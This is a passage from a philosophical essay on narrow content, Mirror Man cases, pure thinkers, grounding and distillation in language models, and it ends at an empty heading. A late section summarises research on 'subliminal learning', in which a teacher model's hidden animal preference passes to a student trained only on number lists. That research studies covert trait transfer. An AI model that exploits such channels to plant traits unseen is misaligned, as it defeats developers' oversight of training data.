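The choice of character also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a transcript shows a pupil who always ignores the thousands column, and the next problem is 1,204 + 1,311. A perfect mathematician would write 2,515, but a perfect predictor of the text would write 515, because the pupil would. We can't idealize the model's answer until we decide whether its task is to add or to continue the pupil's work, and the same weights can do both.

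## Objections to epistemic intensions as internal content

Even a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to reason from a description of each scenario. For duplicates to share epistemic intensions, that description must use only neutral words, whose meanings can't differ between duplicates as they do in Twin Earth cases, and it must still determine whether each thought that isn't vague is true in the scenario. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer doubt that any language can meet both requirements.

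### Running out of neutral words

"Liquid" may not be neutral, since people on some planet might use it for very fine powders. Each substitute may have broad content too, as with the descriptions meant to replace "water". If we keep removing words, the description may no longer settle whether the lakes contain water.

Chalmers thinks we can stop well before that point, with words such as "cause" and "two". A word such as "law" may be neutral in one use and not in another, so the description would need a stricter word that has only the neutral use. For those who think that speakers always defer to others, Chalmers suggests comparing whole communities that match internally, and counting a word as neutral if matching speakers in those communities always use it for the same thing. But he accepts that the word's meaning then depends on what is inside the community rather than the speaker. The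 community that wrote a network's training text isn't part of its weights, so this answer wouldn't let the weights alone fix an epistemic intension.

One could also treat narrowness as a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. Twin Oscar doesn't believe that water is wet, but he does believe that the colorless, odorless liquid called "water" is wet. Finding a duplicate without this second belief requires imagining a stranger case than Twin Earth, such as the planet where "liquid" means a powder. The second belief is therefore narrower, though not completely narrow. It may be narrow enough for someone interpreting a model whose users all mean the usual thing by "liquid", but the interpretation then depends on a fact about the users as well as on the weights.

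Sawyer objects in *The Nature of Content* that the narrow contents in such theories don't represent anything, and so aren't recognizable as contents. Chalmers can reply that an epistemic intension divides the ways the world might be into those that fit a thought and those that don't, which seems to be just what representing involves. This reply requires a neutral vocabulary rich enough to specify those ways. The dispute is hard to settle, because neither a long list of neutral words nor the discovery of one more broad word would prove whether neutral words are enough to describe a world.

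### Two conditions on narrow content

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018) provides the definition of narrow content that required deciding where an agent ends. It also raises a problem that would remain even if every scenario had a neutral description. According to *Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne 2020), the claim that content is "in the head" is uninteresting until its defenders say what the content is supposed to do.

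They define a content assignment as a function that gives a content to every possible thought, where a thought is a particular state of an agent. A content is, or at least determines, a function from indices to truth values. An index lists the circumstances in which we evaluate the thought, and in the simplest case it is a possible world.

A thought's qualitative agential profile consists of the qualities and internal relations that its narrow content may depend on, and it covers the agent's whole inner history. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, compares a thought's profile to the position of a brick in a house. If two houses are duplicates, the brick at the top left of one porch has the same structural position as the matching brick in the other. The profile leaves out the identity of particular things. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow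 Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, give the example that being square is a qualitative property but being Yasmine's neural firing number 347 is not.

Let $Q(a)$ be the profile of a thought $a$, $C(a)$ its content, $i_a$ the index at which it occurs and $V(a)$ its truth value. A content assignment is narrow if thoughts with the same profile always get the same content:

$$Q(a)=Q(b)\ \Rightarrow\ C(a)=C(b).$$

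It is easy to satisfy this condition by giving every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4. But that would make every thought true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore also ask whether an assignment is truth-conditional, meaning that a thought's content and its circumstances together give the truth value it really has:

$$C(a)(i_a)=V(a).$$

Now take two thoughts with the same profile and the same index. If both conditions hold, the thoughts must have the same truth value:

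$$V(a)=C(a)(i_a)=C(b)(i_b)=V(b).$$

A single pair of thoughts with the same profile and index but different truth values is therefore a counterexample. An internalist can avoid it by adding something to the index that distinguishes the two thoughts, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne then look for another pair.

### World, agent and time

If an index is only a possible world, two duplicates in the same world raise a problem. In a case from the encyclopedia, Varnsen and Twin Varnsen sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250". Varnsen is in room 250, but his twin is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same profile and occur in the same world, yet only Varnsen's is true. Adding the agent to the index solves this, because both thoughts can then have the same content, which is true for an agent in a world if that agent is in room 250 there.

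The same problem can arise for one agent at two times. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Loop Lady has an inner life that repeats exactly, forever. As Byrne describes her, she travels back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, and her thoughts about "water" on the two planets can differ in truth value. The example needs endless repetition because a profile covers the agent's whole history, and in an ordinary life the later thought would have a different past. The internalist can reply by adding the time to the index.

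An index now consists of a world, an agent and a time, which is how Chalmers usually represents a scenario. Mirror Man is a counterexample to this version. The two halves of his brain are mirror images, and each contains a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". In the left half, the name refers to a person on his left. In the right half, it refers to a wax figure on his right that looks exactly like that person. The left thought is true and the right one is false, but they have the same profile and occur in the same agent at the same time.

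Adding a location to the index wouldn't help either, according to Yli-Vakkuri's abstract for a talk in the University of Guelph's *Speaker Series*.

Mirror Man also threatens the link between epistemic intensions and a priori reasoning. If the conditional "if Kit is human, then Kit is human" uses the left thought twice, the subject needs no evidence to accept it. If it uses the left thought first and the right thought second, it is false, because the left thought is about a person and the right thought is about a wax figure. Yet the two thoughts have the same narrow content, so Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude that narrow content can't explain why only one of the conditionals is a priori. This matters more to Chalmers than to Fodor or Segal, because he defines epistemic intensions in terms of which conditionals are a priori.

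An internalist might explain the difference by a link inside Mirror Man instead of by content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne illustrate this with four identical spheres, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square. A is joined only to B, and C only to D. All four have the same profile, since each is joined to exactly one other, so their profiles don't determine which spheres are joined. Likewise, whether two uses of "Kit" are linked can be an internal fact that neither profile includes. Researchers could look for such links in a network's connections. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have reservations about this proposal too, because two uses of a name can feel securely linked even when they refer to different things.

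### Is Mirror Man one thinker with two thoughts?

Hattiangadi (2019, *In Defence of Narrow Content*) calls the argument a powerful challenge to some of the most influential forms of internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two agents. Mirror Man would then be no harder to deal with than Varnsen and his twin. Jerzak (2020, *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*) similarly asks what makes Mirror Man one agent instead of a pair of conjoined twins, and whether his halves work together. Hattiangadi's answer is attractive if the halves never exchange information, but much less so if they jointly control his speech and movements.

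Chalmers and Jerzak also question whether the halves are exact duplicates. Jerzak supposes that oranges and lemons differ only in the orientation of one molecule, limonene, which has two mirror-image forms. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne hold that a left glove and a right glove can be intrinsic duplicates, so they would have to say the same of the orange and the lemon. But a baker who asked for a lemon could reasonably complain about getting the orange, which suggests that the two are not duplicates.

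Jerzak then imagines that a glove in a Paris vault fixes what "left" means. A thought's content might depend on its profile and on whether the thought is on the side of its agent that counts as left by the glove's standard. This content would strictly be broad, but it would depend on the surroundings far less than the content of Oscar's thoughts about water does. This is a good answer to the original case, but the encyclopedia notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that don't depend on mirror images or a divided brain.

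*Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways of interpreting the case and argues that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them.

### Giving contents to whole agents

Another response is to stop assigning contents to individual thoughts. Byrne prefers to treat believing that snow is white as a property of a whole person and ask whether that person's duplicates must have it too. Jerzak points out that Stalnaker, who denies that we can identify a belief apart from its content, would not accept that each half of a brain contains a thought still to be interpreted.

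Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think this framework would miss some kinds of externalism. They imagine two duplicate brains, each with one belief in a red hemisphere and another in a blue one. The red hemisphere's belief is that *p* and the blue one's is that *q*, unless a baboon is nearby, in which case the contents are swapped. Both people believe *p* and *q* either way, so they match as whole agents, even though their surroundings affect the content of each belief.

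Byrne answers that we could remove the blue hemisphere from both brains. The person far from the baboon would then probably believe only *p*, and the one near it only *q*, so the whole agents would differ in their beliefs. He also supposes that, with both hemispheres in place, the sentence in the red hemisphere causes each person to go to the pub, while the one in the blue hemisphere has no effect. The person far from the baboon then goes because she believes *p*, and the one near it goes because she believes *q*. The baboon therefore affects the explanation of what a whole person does, even though the two people have the same beliefs.

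Byrne still thinks Mirror Man is a counterexample to internalism, and that an internalist who gives up separate thoughts has fewer ways to respond. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Byrne*, maintain that assigning contents to individual thoughts better suits internalists' usual aims. According to the encyclopedia, though, they also describe a way of assigning contents to whole agents under which Mirror Man would not threaten internalism. This would be of limited use for interpreting networks, because a researcher who patches one activation wants to know what that state represents, and a list of the whole system's beliefs wouldn't show that.

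Sawyer agrees with Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne that narrow content has no theoretical use, but she thinks examples involving "that" and "I" are poor evidence for this conclusion. Suppose Alfred points at a zebra called Zed and thinks "that is a zebra". In another situation he has the same thought while pointing at Dez, a disguised donkey. Following Burge, Sawyer holds that Alfred applies one content to two animals, so the fact that only the first thought is true shows nothing very interesting about his mind. Mirror Man could likewise apply one content to both the person and the wax figure.

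This seems a natural way to describe such cases, but it leaves the content without a truth value until we add an object. It also doesn't explain the a priori conditionals, since it gives both of them the same content. Paul Pietroski makes a related proposal. In *Reply to Pietroski*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) argue that an internalist can't escape Mirror Man by denying that a content and an index determine what a thought is true of.

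### Two users who know a Kit

Language models make something like Mirror Man common. Suppose that Ana and Ben use the same model, and each sends it the message "Kit works in Leeds. Which city does Kit work in?" They have different colleagues in mind. Ana's Kit does work in Leeds, but Ben's Kit moved to York last week. One processor handles both messages together, the model answers "Leeds" to each, and neither user writes again. (If one conversation continued, the states would have different profiles, because a profile covers the agent's whole history.)

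Every activation is the same in both runs. If the users' intentions determine who "Kit" refers to, the state that represents Kit as working in Leeds is true in Ana's run and false in Ben's. Whether this is a counterexample depends on what we count as the agent.

| Agent | Number of agents | Can a shared content give both states the right truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One | No, because the world, agent and time are all the same |
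| The processor | One | No, for the same reason |
| The virtual instance | Two | Yes, for example "the Kit this conversation is about works in Leeds" |

If the model is the agent, it is like a Mirror Man with as many halves as it has matching conversations. If each instance is an agent, Ana's and Ben's instances are like Varnsen and his twin. There is good reason, apart from saving internalism, to treat the instance as the subject of passing states, since it contains the cache on which they depend. Hattiangadi's answer to Mirror Man is similar, but this answer is more convincing here because neither run affects the other.

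### Two identical subnetworks

The choice of agent no longer helps if the matching states are in one network during one run. Suppose an office uses a small network to order lunches. Ana's team and Ben's team each have a channel for reporting who is in. Let $x$ be 1 if Ana's channel carries the message "Kit is in the office" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the same for Ben's channel. The network computes

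$$u=\max(0,x),\qquad v=\max(0,y),\qquad \text{lunches}=u+v.$$

One morning both teams send the message. Ana's Kit is in the office, but Ben's Kit has gone home without telling anyone. Both $u$ and $v$ are 1, and the network orders two lunches. If these states represent what the messages report, $u$ is true and $v$ is false. Each subnetwork here has only one unit, but the example also works with larger subnetworks if they are identical.

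The two states have the same activation, and each affects the output through a weight of 1. Swapping the two units together with their connections leaves the weights unchanged. The states differ only because one channel comes from Ana's team and the other from Ben's, which is a fact about the network's surroundings.

Jerzak's appeal to left and right doesn't apply, because the subnetworks are copies, not mirror images. On a real machine, $u$ and $v$ would have different memory addresses. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne say that the lesson of Mirror Man also applies to agents whose asymmetries are irrelevant to psychology. A memory address isn't part of the weights, and it seems irrelevant to who is in the office.

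Counting the lunches takes the whole network, and neither subnetwork can do it alone, so we have reason not to treat each subnetwork as an agent. And if we added an agent whenever two matching states differed in truth value, "agent" would just mean "state".

This problem mainly concerns networks that process several inputs in parallel. A language model that reads a single text would rarely face it. If both teams' reports appeared in one transcript, the later report would be at a different position and follow different text, so the two states would usually differ. A content could then include the position, as in "the Kit in the first report".

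### Making truth relative to thoughts

An internalist could add the thought itself to the index. Mirror Man's two thoughts would then have different indices, as would $u$ and $v$, and no similar pair could be a counterexample. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that this makes their two conditions too easy to satisfy. We could give every thought the same content, a function that takes a thought and a world and returns "true" if the thought is true in that world. The function would always give the right answer, but "Kit is in the office" and "2 + 2 = 5" would have the same content, and a log that recorded the contents of a model's beliefs would have the same entry on every line.

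Bourget and Mendelovici reply that a content assignment should give a thought only contents that the thought really represents. This requirement excludes the trivial function, but it doesn't determine which contents a state represents. Chalmers thinks the approach may have promise, since we seem able to think "the thinker of this very thought is human", and the truth of that thought depends on which thought it is.

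Speaks (2020), in *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism*, explores several ways of developing the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that any version that gives the right results about a priori knowledge turns into quasi-internalism. Quasi-internalism holds that content depends on what is inside the agent, but that duplicates need not share it. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Speaks*, say they don't particularly disagree with anything in his discussion.

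### Internal content that duplicates don't share

Quasi-internalism drops the restriction to qualitative properties. It also counts an agent's particular thoughts and experiences as internal, and these can make a difference to content even when they match exactly. Bourget and Mendelovici, who favor this view, suggest that each of Mirror Man's thoughts picks out its object as "the person that caused this experience". He has two experiences, so the thoughts have different contents. Chalmers similarly uses a marked experience for someone who sees two identical red spots, and he has called a view of this kind "internalist enough to be interesting".

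Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne consider the rule that thoughts with the same internal particulars have the same content, and suspect that it is too weak to be interesting. One of their arguments is that an event inside a thinker may exist in only one possible world. If so, no two possible thoughts have all the same internal particulars. The rule would then never apply to two different thoughts, so every theory of content would satisfy it, including Putnam's.

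Bourget and Mendelovici answer with the example of Tom Hanks's nose. Suppose we define an object exactly like his nose except that it can exist only in the actual world. Hanks can have that object on his face only if everything else in the universe is as it actually is, including how close Halley's Comet came to him. Having it is therefore not an internal property of Hanks. The same goes for any event that can exist in only one world, so such events don't belong among the facts that are supposed to fix content. They add that the argument proves too much, because it would also make it trivially true that moral facts depend on non-moral ones. These replies seem right, and quasi-internalism is a real alternative to externalism.

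But it gives up something Fodor wanted. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that common arguments for internalism, such as those from the explanation of behavior, don't require content to depend only on qualities. Fodor, however, argued that duplicates have the same causal powers and so must share the content that explains what they do. In the lunch network, $u$ and $v$ have the same effect on the order. If one represents Ana's Kit and the other Ben's, this difference in content doesn't explain any difference in what the network does.

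A quasi-internalist account also makes the weights insufficient to determine a state's content. On such an account, $u$ might represent that the person whose report caused this very state is in the office. A copy of the network on another machine would have a state with the same activation and connections, but "this very state" would refer to a different state, perhaps one caused by a different person's report. Someone who had only the weights could at most work out the pattern that all such contents share, and only after settling what the inputs mean. To know which content a state had, they would also need to know which state it was. An engineer could record the run and unit in which each state occurred, but the weights alone can't provide this information because they are the same in every run.

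## Pure thinkers and thought without senses

A model that receives only text may lack the perceptual concepts on which, in Chalmers's theory, much of a person's thought depends. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks how much a being could think if it had never had senses at all. He first gave the paper in January 2023 as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Many researchers were then arguing that language models can't think because nothing connects their words to the world. He puts one version of their argument as follows:

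1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Language models therefore lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the claim that thought requires senses, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. He formulates it as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at some time was able to sense at that time or earlier. He counts a capacity as sensing if it takes in information from outside, involves sensory experience or uses picture-like representations. This broad definition makes the thesis harder to refute.

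The words "or earlier" in the sense-thought thesis matter for narrow content because they would make having any thoughts at all depend on history. A woman who lost all her senses last year could presumably go on thinking. In a kind of case that Peter Unger devised, an exact duplicate of her comes into existence without ever having sensed anything. According to the thesis, she thinks and her duplicate doesn't. A defender can avoid this result by requiring a present capacity instead, either for sensing or for something similar, such as visual imagery.

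### The floating man

Chalmers's counterexample to the thesis is a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no imagery. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he feels no current of air, and his limbs don't touch one another. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or of anything outside him.

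The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. There has probably never been a human one. Helen Keller was deaf and blind but could touch, taste and smell, and a baby with no senses at all would almost certainly never learn to think. Chalmers therefore considers nonhuman thinkers, as earlier philosophers did. Aristotle and Aquinas held that human thought depends on the senses, but they allowed that angels think without them. Chalmers's own example is an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

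1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to distrust either the conceiving or the step from it to possibility.
3. There is no defeater in this case.
4. A pure thinker is therefore possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

Water is an example of how a defeater could work. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but if Putnam is right, nothing without hydrogen could have been water. Thinking might similarly turn out to have a hidden essence that involves the senses. The AI system would then only be "schminking", Chalmers's word for something that resembles thinking but lacks its essence. Chalmers doubts that our concept of thinking is tied to human beings in this way. He also says that a system that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks.

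Several theories might supply such an essence, but only in strong versions that apply to all thoughts. Chalmers argues that the evidence supports only weaker versions, which apply to some:

- **Concept empiricism** holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the strong version for people, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.
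- **Externalism** is plausible for concepts such as water. But Burge's argument shows only that someone *can* have the concept of two by deferring to other speakers, not that everyone who has it must defer.
- **The extended mind thesis** holds that thinking can include the use of outside tools. Andy Clark and Chalmers defended it by comparing processes outside the head with similar ones inside, which assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
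- **Embodied and enactive theories** hold that thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement. Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is hard to see why it would require a body.

This puts the burden of proof on those who defend the strong versions, but it doesn't show that those versions are false. Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview.

### What a pure thinker could think

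A pure thinker could go well beyond arithmetic. The table gives Chalmers's verdicts, some of them tentative.

| Concept | Could a pure thinker have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| And, exists, two, plus | Yes | The senses seem to play no essential part, and Twin Earth cases are hard to construct |
| I, think, judge | Yes | Knowing that "I think" is true may take introspection, but thinking it takes no senses |
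| Cause, law, property, truth | Yes | The same as for "and" and "two" |
| Time | Perhaps | The thinker might notice one thought following another |
| Space | In part | It could grasp the mathematics of space, but not space as we perceive it |
| Red, loud, painful | In part | Full possession requires the experience |
| Walking, singing | In part | Full possession requires perceiving one's own body |
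| That (said of a visible object) | No | It perceives no objects, though it might pick out its own thoughts |
| Obama, water | Only by description | It has no causal connection to the man or the liquid |

To explain the verdict on "red", Chalmers refers to Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about color. She knows how red relates to other colors but not what it is like to see it. A pure thinker would be in a similar position about almost everything outside its mind. It could wonder whether something causes its thoughts, or whether there are three quantities related by a certain law, without knowing what those quantities are. Chalmers calls this a largely "structuralist" thinker.

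Chalmers insists that these structural thoughts have truth conditions, whereas Piantadosi and Hill offered conceptual roles as an alternative to reference. Newman's objection is that such truth conditions would be nearly empty if any pattern among enough things could satisfy them. But Chalmers counts "cause" and "law" as structural concepts, so a coincidental pattern wouldn't make the thought about the three quantities true. This reply works only if something inside the thinker makes its concept of a law stand for laws rather than mere patterns.

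### A thinker that can read

Language models have inputs and outputs, so Chalmers also considers a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces text but has no other senses. Chalmers thinks that if it read that Obama is from Hawaii and was president of the United States from 2009, it could start to think about Obama himself, much as we think about people we know only from newspapers. A chain of use connects the text to the man, and a similar chain could give the thinker/talker the concept of water. If someone writes "that person is hungry", it could also think about that person by relying on what the writer saw.

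By stipulation, a thinker/talker understands what it reads. This leaves open whether a language model can borrow reference in the same way, since it may lack the intention that Kripke's account requires. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 proposal by Koch that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text.

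Reference borrowed from other speakers is broad. Chalmers grants that if physically identical thinker/talkers on Earth and Twin Earth process the same "water" tokens, one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. His case for thought without senses therefore makes only part of their content narrow. That part consists of thoughts about logic and arithmetic, thoughts about thinking, and hypotheses built from concepts such as cause and law. It can also include a description of water, such as "whatever people call 'water' where my text comes from", but not the reference to a particular liquid. Their grasp of how red relates to other colors may also be narrow, but they rely on other speakers for the rest of the concept.

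Chalmers's slides for the address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), give an example of how much structure text can supply. A model trained on many questions and answers about the New York subway would learn that City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street on certain lines. With enough such answers, it could form a hypothesis about the whole subway network. If a twin New York had the same subway map, models trained in the two cities could share this hypothesis, although "City Hall" would refer to a different station in each.

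The narrow part of content may be smaller for a language model than for a pure thinker, because a model learns even the word "two" from people. Chalmers claims only that a thinker who *doesn't* defer to others could have the concept of two without help from its surroundings. To test whether a model defers, we could tell it that mathematicians now say two and two make five. If it accepts this as a discovery about numbers, its concept of two may be deferential. If it concludes that mathematicians have started using the words differently, its own way of adding probably matters more to what it means by "two".

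### Color and space in models trained on text

Experiments can measure how much a model has learned about the structure of color from text. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained on text arranged colors and spatial directions much as models trained on images did. More recent results on color are less favorable. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave models people's descriptions of colors, such as "dull teal". They compared distances between the resulting activations with distances in CIE-LAB, which approximates how different two colors look to people.

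A perfect match would score 1, and shuffled data scored close to zero. On samples of 122 English descriptions, five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the last layer. In the full data, descriptions with a basic color word such as "red" peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, and the others at 0.07 to 0.10. In three of the five models, the match on the small samples was best before the first layer of attention. At that point the activations reflect only which words a description contains, so the models hadn't yet computed anything about the color.

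The activations still carried plenty of information about color. A simple classifier using Mistral-7B's activations sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also arranged colors in partly similar ways across languages. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned how languages describe colors but not how colors look. Mary knows more than this, because she understands how the colors themselves are related.

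Ratings of words show a similar gap. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models, all now old, to rate about 4,442 words. The questions included how exciting a word is and how much people experience the thing it names by smell. For each question, they tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than two people's ratings were to each other. The table counts the questions on which they found no such shortfall.

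| Model | Training | Emotion, imagery and similar | Senses | Bodily movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4's results suggest that images help, but Gemini's show that they aren't enough. Good ratings don't require new sensory input either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings. This raised the correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among words from 0.19 to 0.72, although the training gave the model only more numbers about smells and textures.

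The way researchers question a model also affects how closely its answers match people's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including recent ones that accept images. When the models freely listed properties of abstract words such as "justice", the kinds of property they listed correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, while groups of people correlated with each other at above 0.9. When the models rated words on 14 scales, including color and space, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. A model can therefore have information about experience that it doesn't use unless someone asks for it.

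There is less evidence about space. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites research showing that language models learn linear representations of space and time. Shea writes in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that language models don't seem to have a cognitive map of space. Both could be right, because a researcher may be able to calculate a city's position from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information to plan a route. Such coordinates would fit Chalmers's view that a being without senses could grasp only the mathematics of space.

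Adding a camera may not settle whether a model has the concept of red. Chalmers points out that an image file is a sequence of numbers that someone could type out as text, and a powerful model might process both versions in much the same way. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model could then have sensory representations too. An internalist has an extra reason to agree when the two versions produce the same activations, because they then differ only in whether the numbers came from a camera or a keyboard.

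### From possible thinkers to actual models

The possibility of a pure thinker doesn't show that any language model thinks, and Chalmers doesn't claim that any does. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject one argument that models can't think, but they hold that if models do think, they probably do so only by association. Purely associative thinking would threaten even a model's narrow content, which for Chalmers depends largely on inference. A system that went from "two plus two" to "four" only because the words often occur together would make no inference. The associative view is harder to defend when a model correctly adds long numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

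The thought experiment may also appeal to us partly because Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious beings that experience their own reasoning. He mentions Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, in which an AI system without senses gradually starts to think, but he admits that the system may have auditory imagery, because it may hear voices in its head. Without the voices, it is less clear what we are conceiving. Chalmers replies that pure thinkers need not be conscious if a being without experience can think. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality who trace all content to experience would deny that such a being can think.

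Other critics hold that words need a causal connection to the world. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) accepts that people learn most words from other words, but only if the content words in a definition are already grounded for the learner. This requirement doesn't obviously apply to "and", which someone could learn by following rules of inference. "Cause" is a harder case, because a critic could say that children learn it by pushing things and seeing them move.

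Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Chalmers in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can refer to the world without senses or a body. But they require that its states carry information about the world and that evolution, learning or training selected those states because they carry it. They think that fine-tuning a model to give accurate answers can meet this condition. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that human raters supply the connection to the world in such training, so the model only inherits it.

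Both sides of that dispute explain reference by something outside the network. If the reference of "two" and "cause" also had to be explained that way, no part of a pure thinker's content would be narrow. But suppose a pure thinker came into existence by accident, as Swampman did. A theory that requires a history of selection for every concept would imply that the thinker's states represent nothing, even while it works through a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers's argument is most persuasive here, because the steps of the proof seem to depend on how the thinker reasons and not on where it came from.

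## Networks with different histories and similar insides

Engineers regularly produce networks with similar insides but different histories, whereas a thinker created by lightning, with no past, is only a thought experiment. They train one network to imitate another, average the weights of several networks, or train networks separately on similar data. The resulting networks are usually near duplicates at best, and the definition of narrow content covers only exact duplicates.

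### Imitating a teacher

In distillation, engineers train one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher has written, or it can match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A common measure of the error at each position is

$$D=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$. If the teacher gives "Paris" 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the error is about 0.19. It is zero only when the probabilities match for every token.

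The teacher's activations don't appear in this formula, so a student can match the teacher's outputs and still work differently inside. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations weren't aligned.

Suppose a student network matches its teacher on every prompt. Both will give the same answer when asked what water is if XYZ turns out to fill the lakes. On an account based only on such dispositions, the word "water" has the same epistemic intension for both, even though the networks aren't duplicates. But a researcher who wants to know the content of a particular activation in the teacher may find nothing in the student that corresponds to it.

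Those who tie content to history face a different problem, because distillation rewards the student for matching the teacher's outputs, whether or not those outputs are accurate about the world. They could say that the student inherits its teacher's contents, as a reader can think about Obama by relying on a newspaper. A student distilled on Twin Earth from a teacher trained on Earth would then have states about H2O.

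### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They told the model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them without telling it about the animal. They then asked the copy 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's default instructions.

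A toy network shows how this is possible. Its one adjustable number, $w$, determines two outputs. The first, $3w$, affects the numbers it writes, and the second, $5w$, affects how often it mentions wolves. At $w=1$ the outputs are 3 and 5. Training a copy to favor wolves raises $w$ to 2, which also raises its number output to 6. A student that starts at $w=1$ and is trained only to produce the 6 must also raise $w$ to 2, so its wolf output rises to 10. If the student's wolf output were $-5w$ instead, the same training would lower that output from −5 to −10.

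Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found something similar in real models. Telling the teacher about the animal shifted its activations in one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, hardly any of the preference passed to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

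Researchers disagree about how much the student must share with the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the amount shared in small Pythia models. They counted the runs in which a student ended up preferring the animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
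|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but isn't necessary. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when the test instructions differed from the training instructions, and that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

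The preference that passes to the student is also less specific than its label suggests. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of evaluations, the student's preference for some other animal, city or color increased more than its preference for the one the teacher favored. That other option was often related to the teacher's favorite.

The student's training text was only about numbers, so its subject matter can't explain the student's new preference for wolves. To explain that preference, we also have to know the student's starting weights. This is awkward for theories on which a state represents what training selected it to represent, because training rewarded the student only for predicting numbers, and the preference is a side effect with no function of its own. It is no objection to externalism about the concept of a wolf, which the student had already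 learned from ordinary text.

### Averaging two networks

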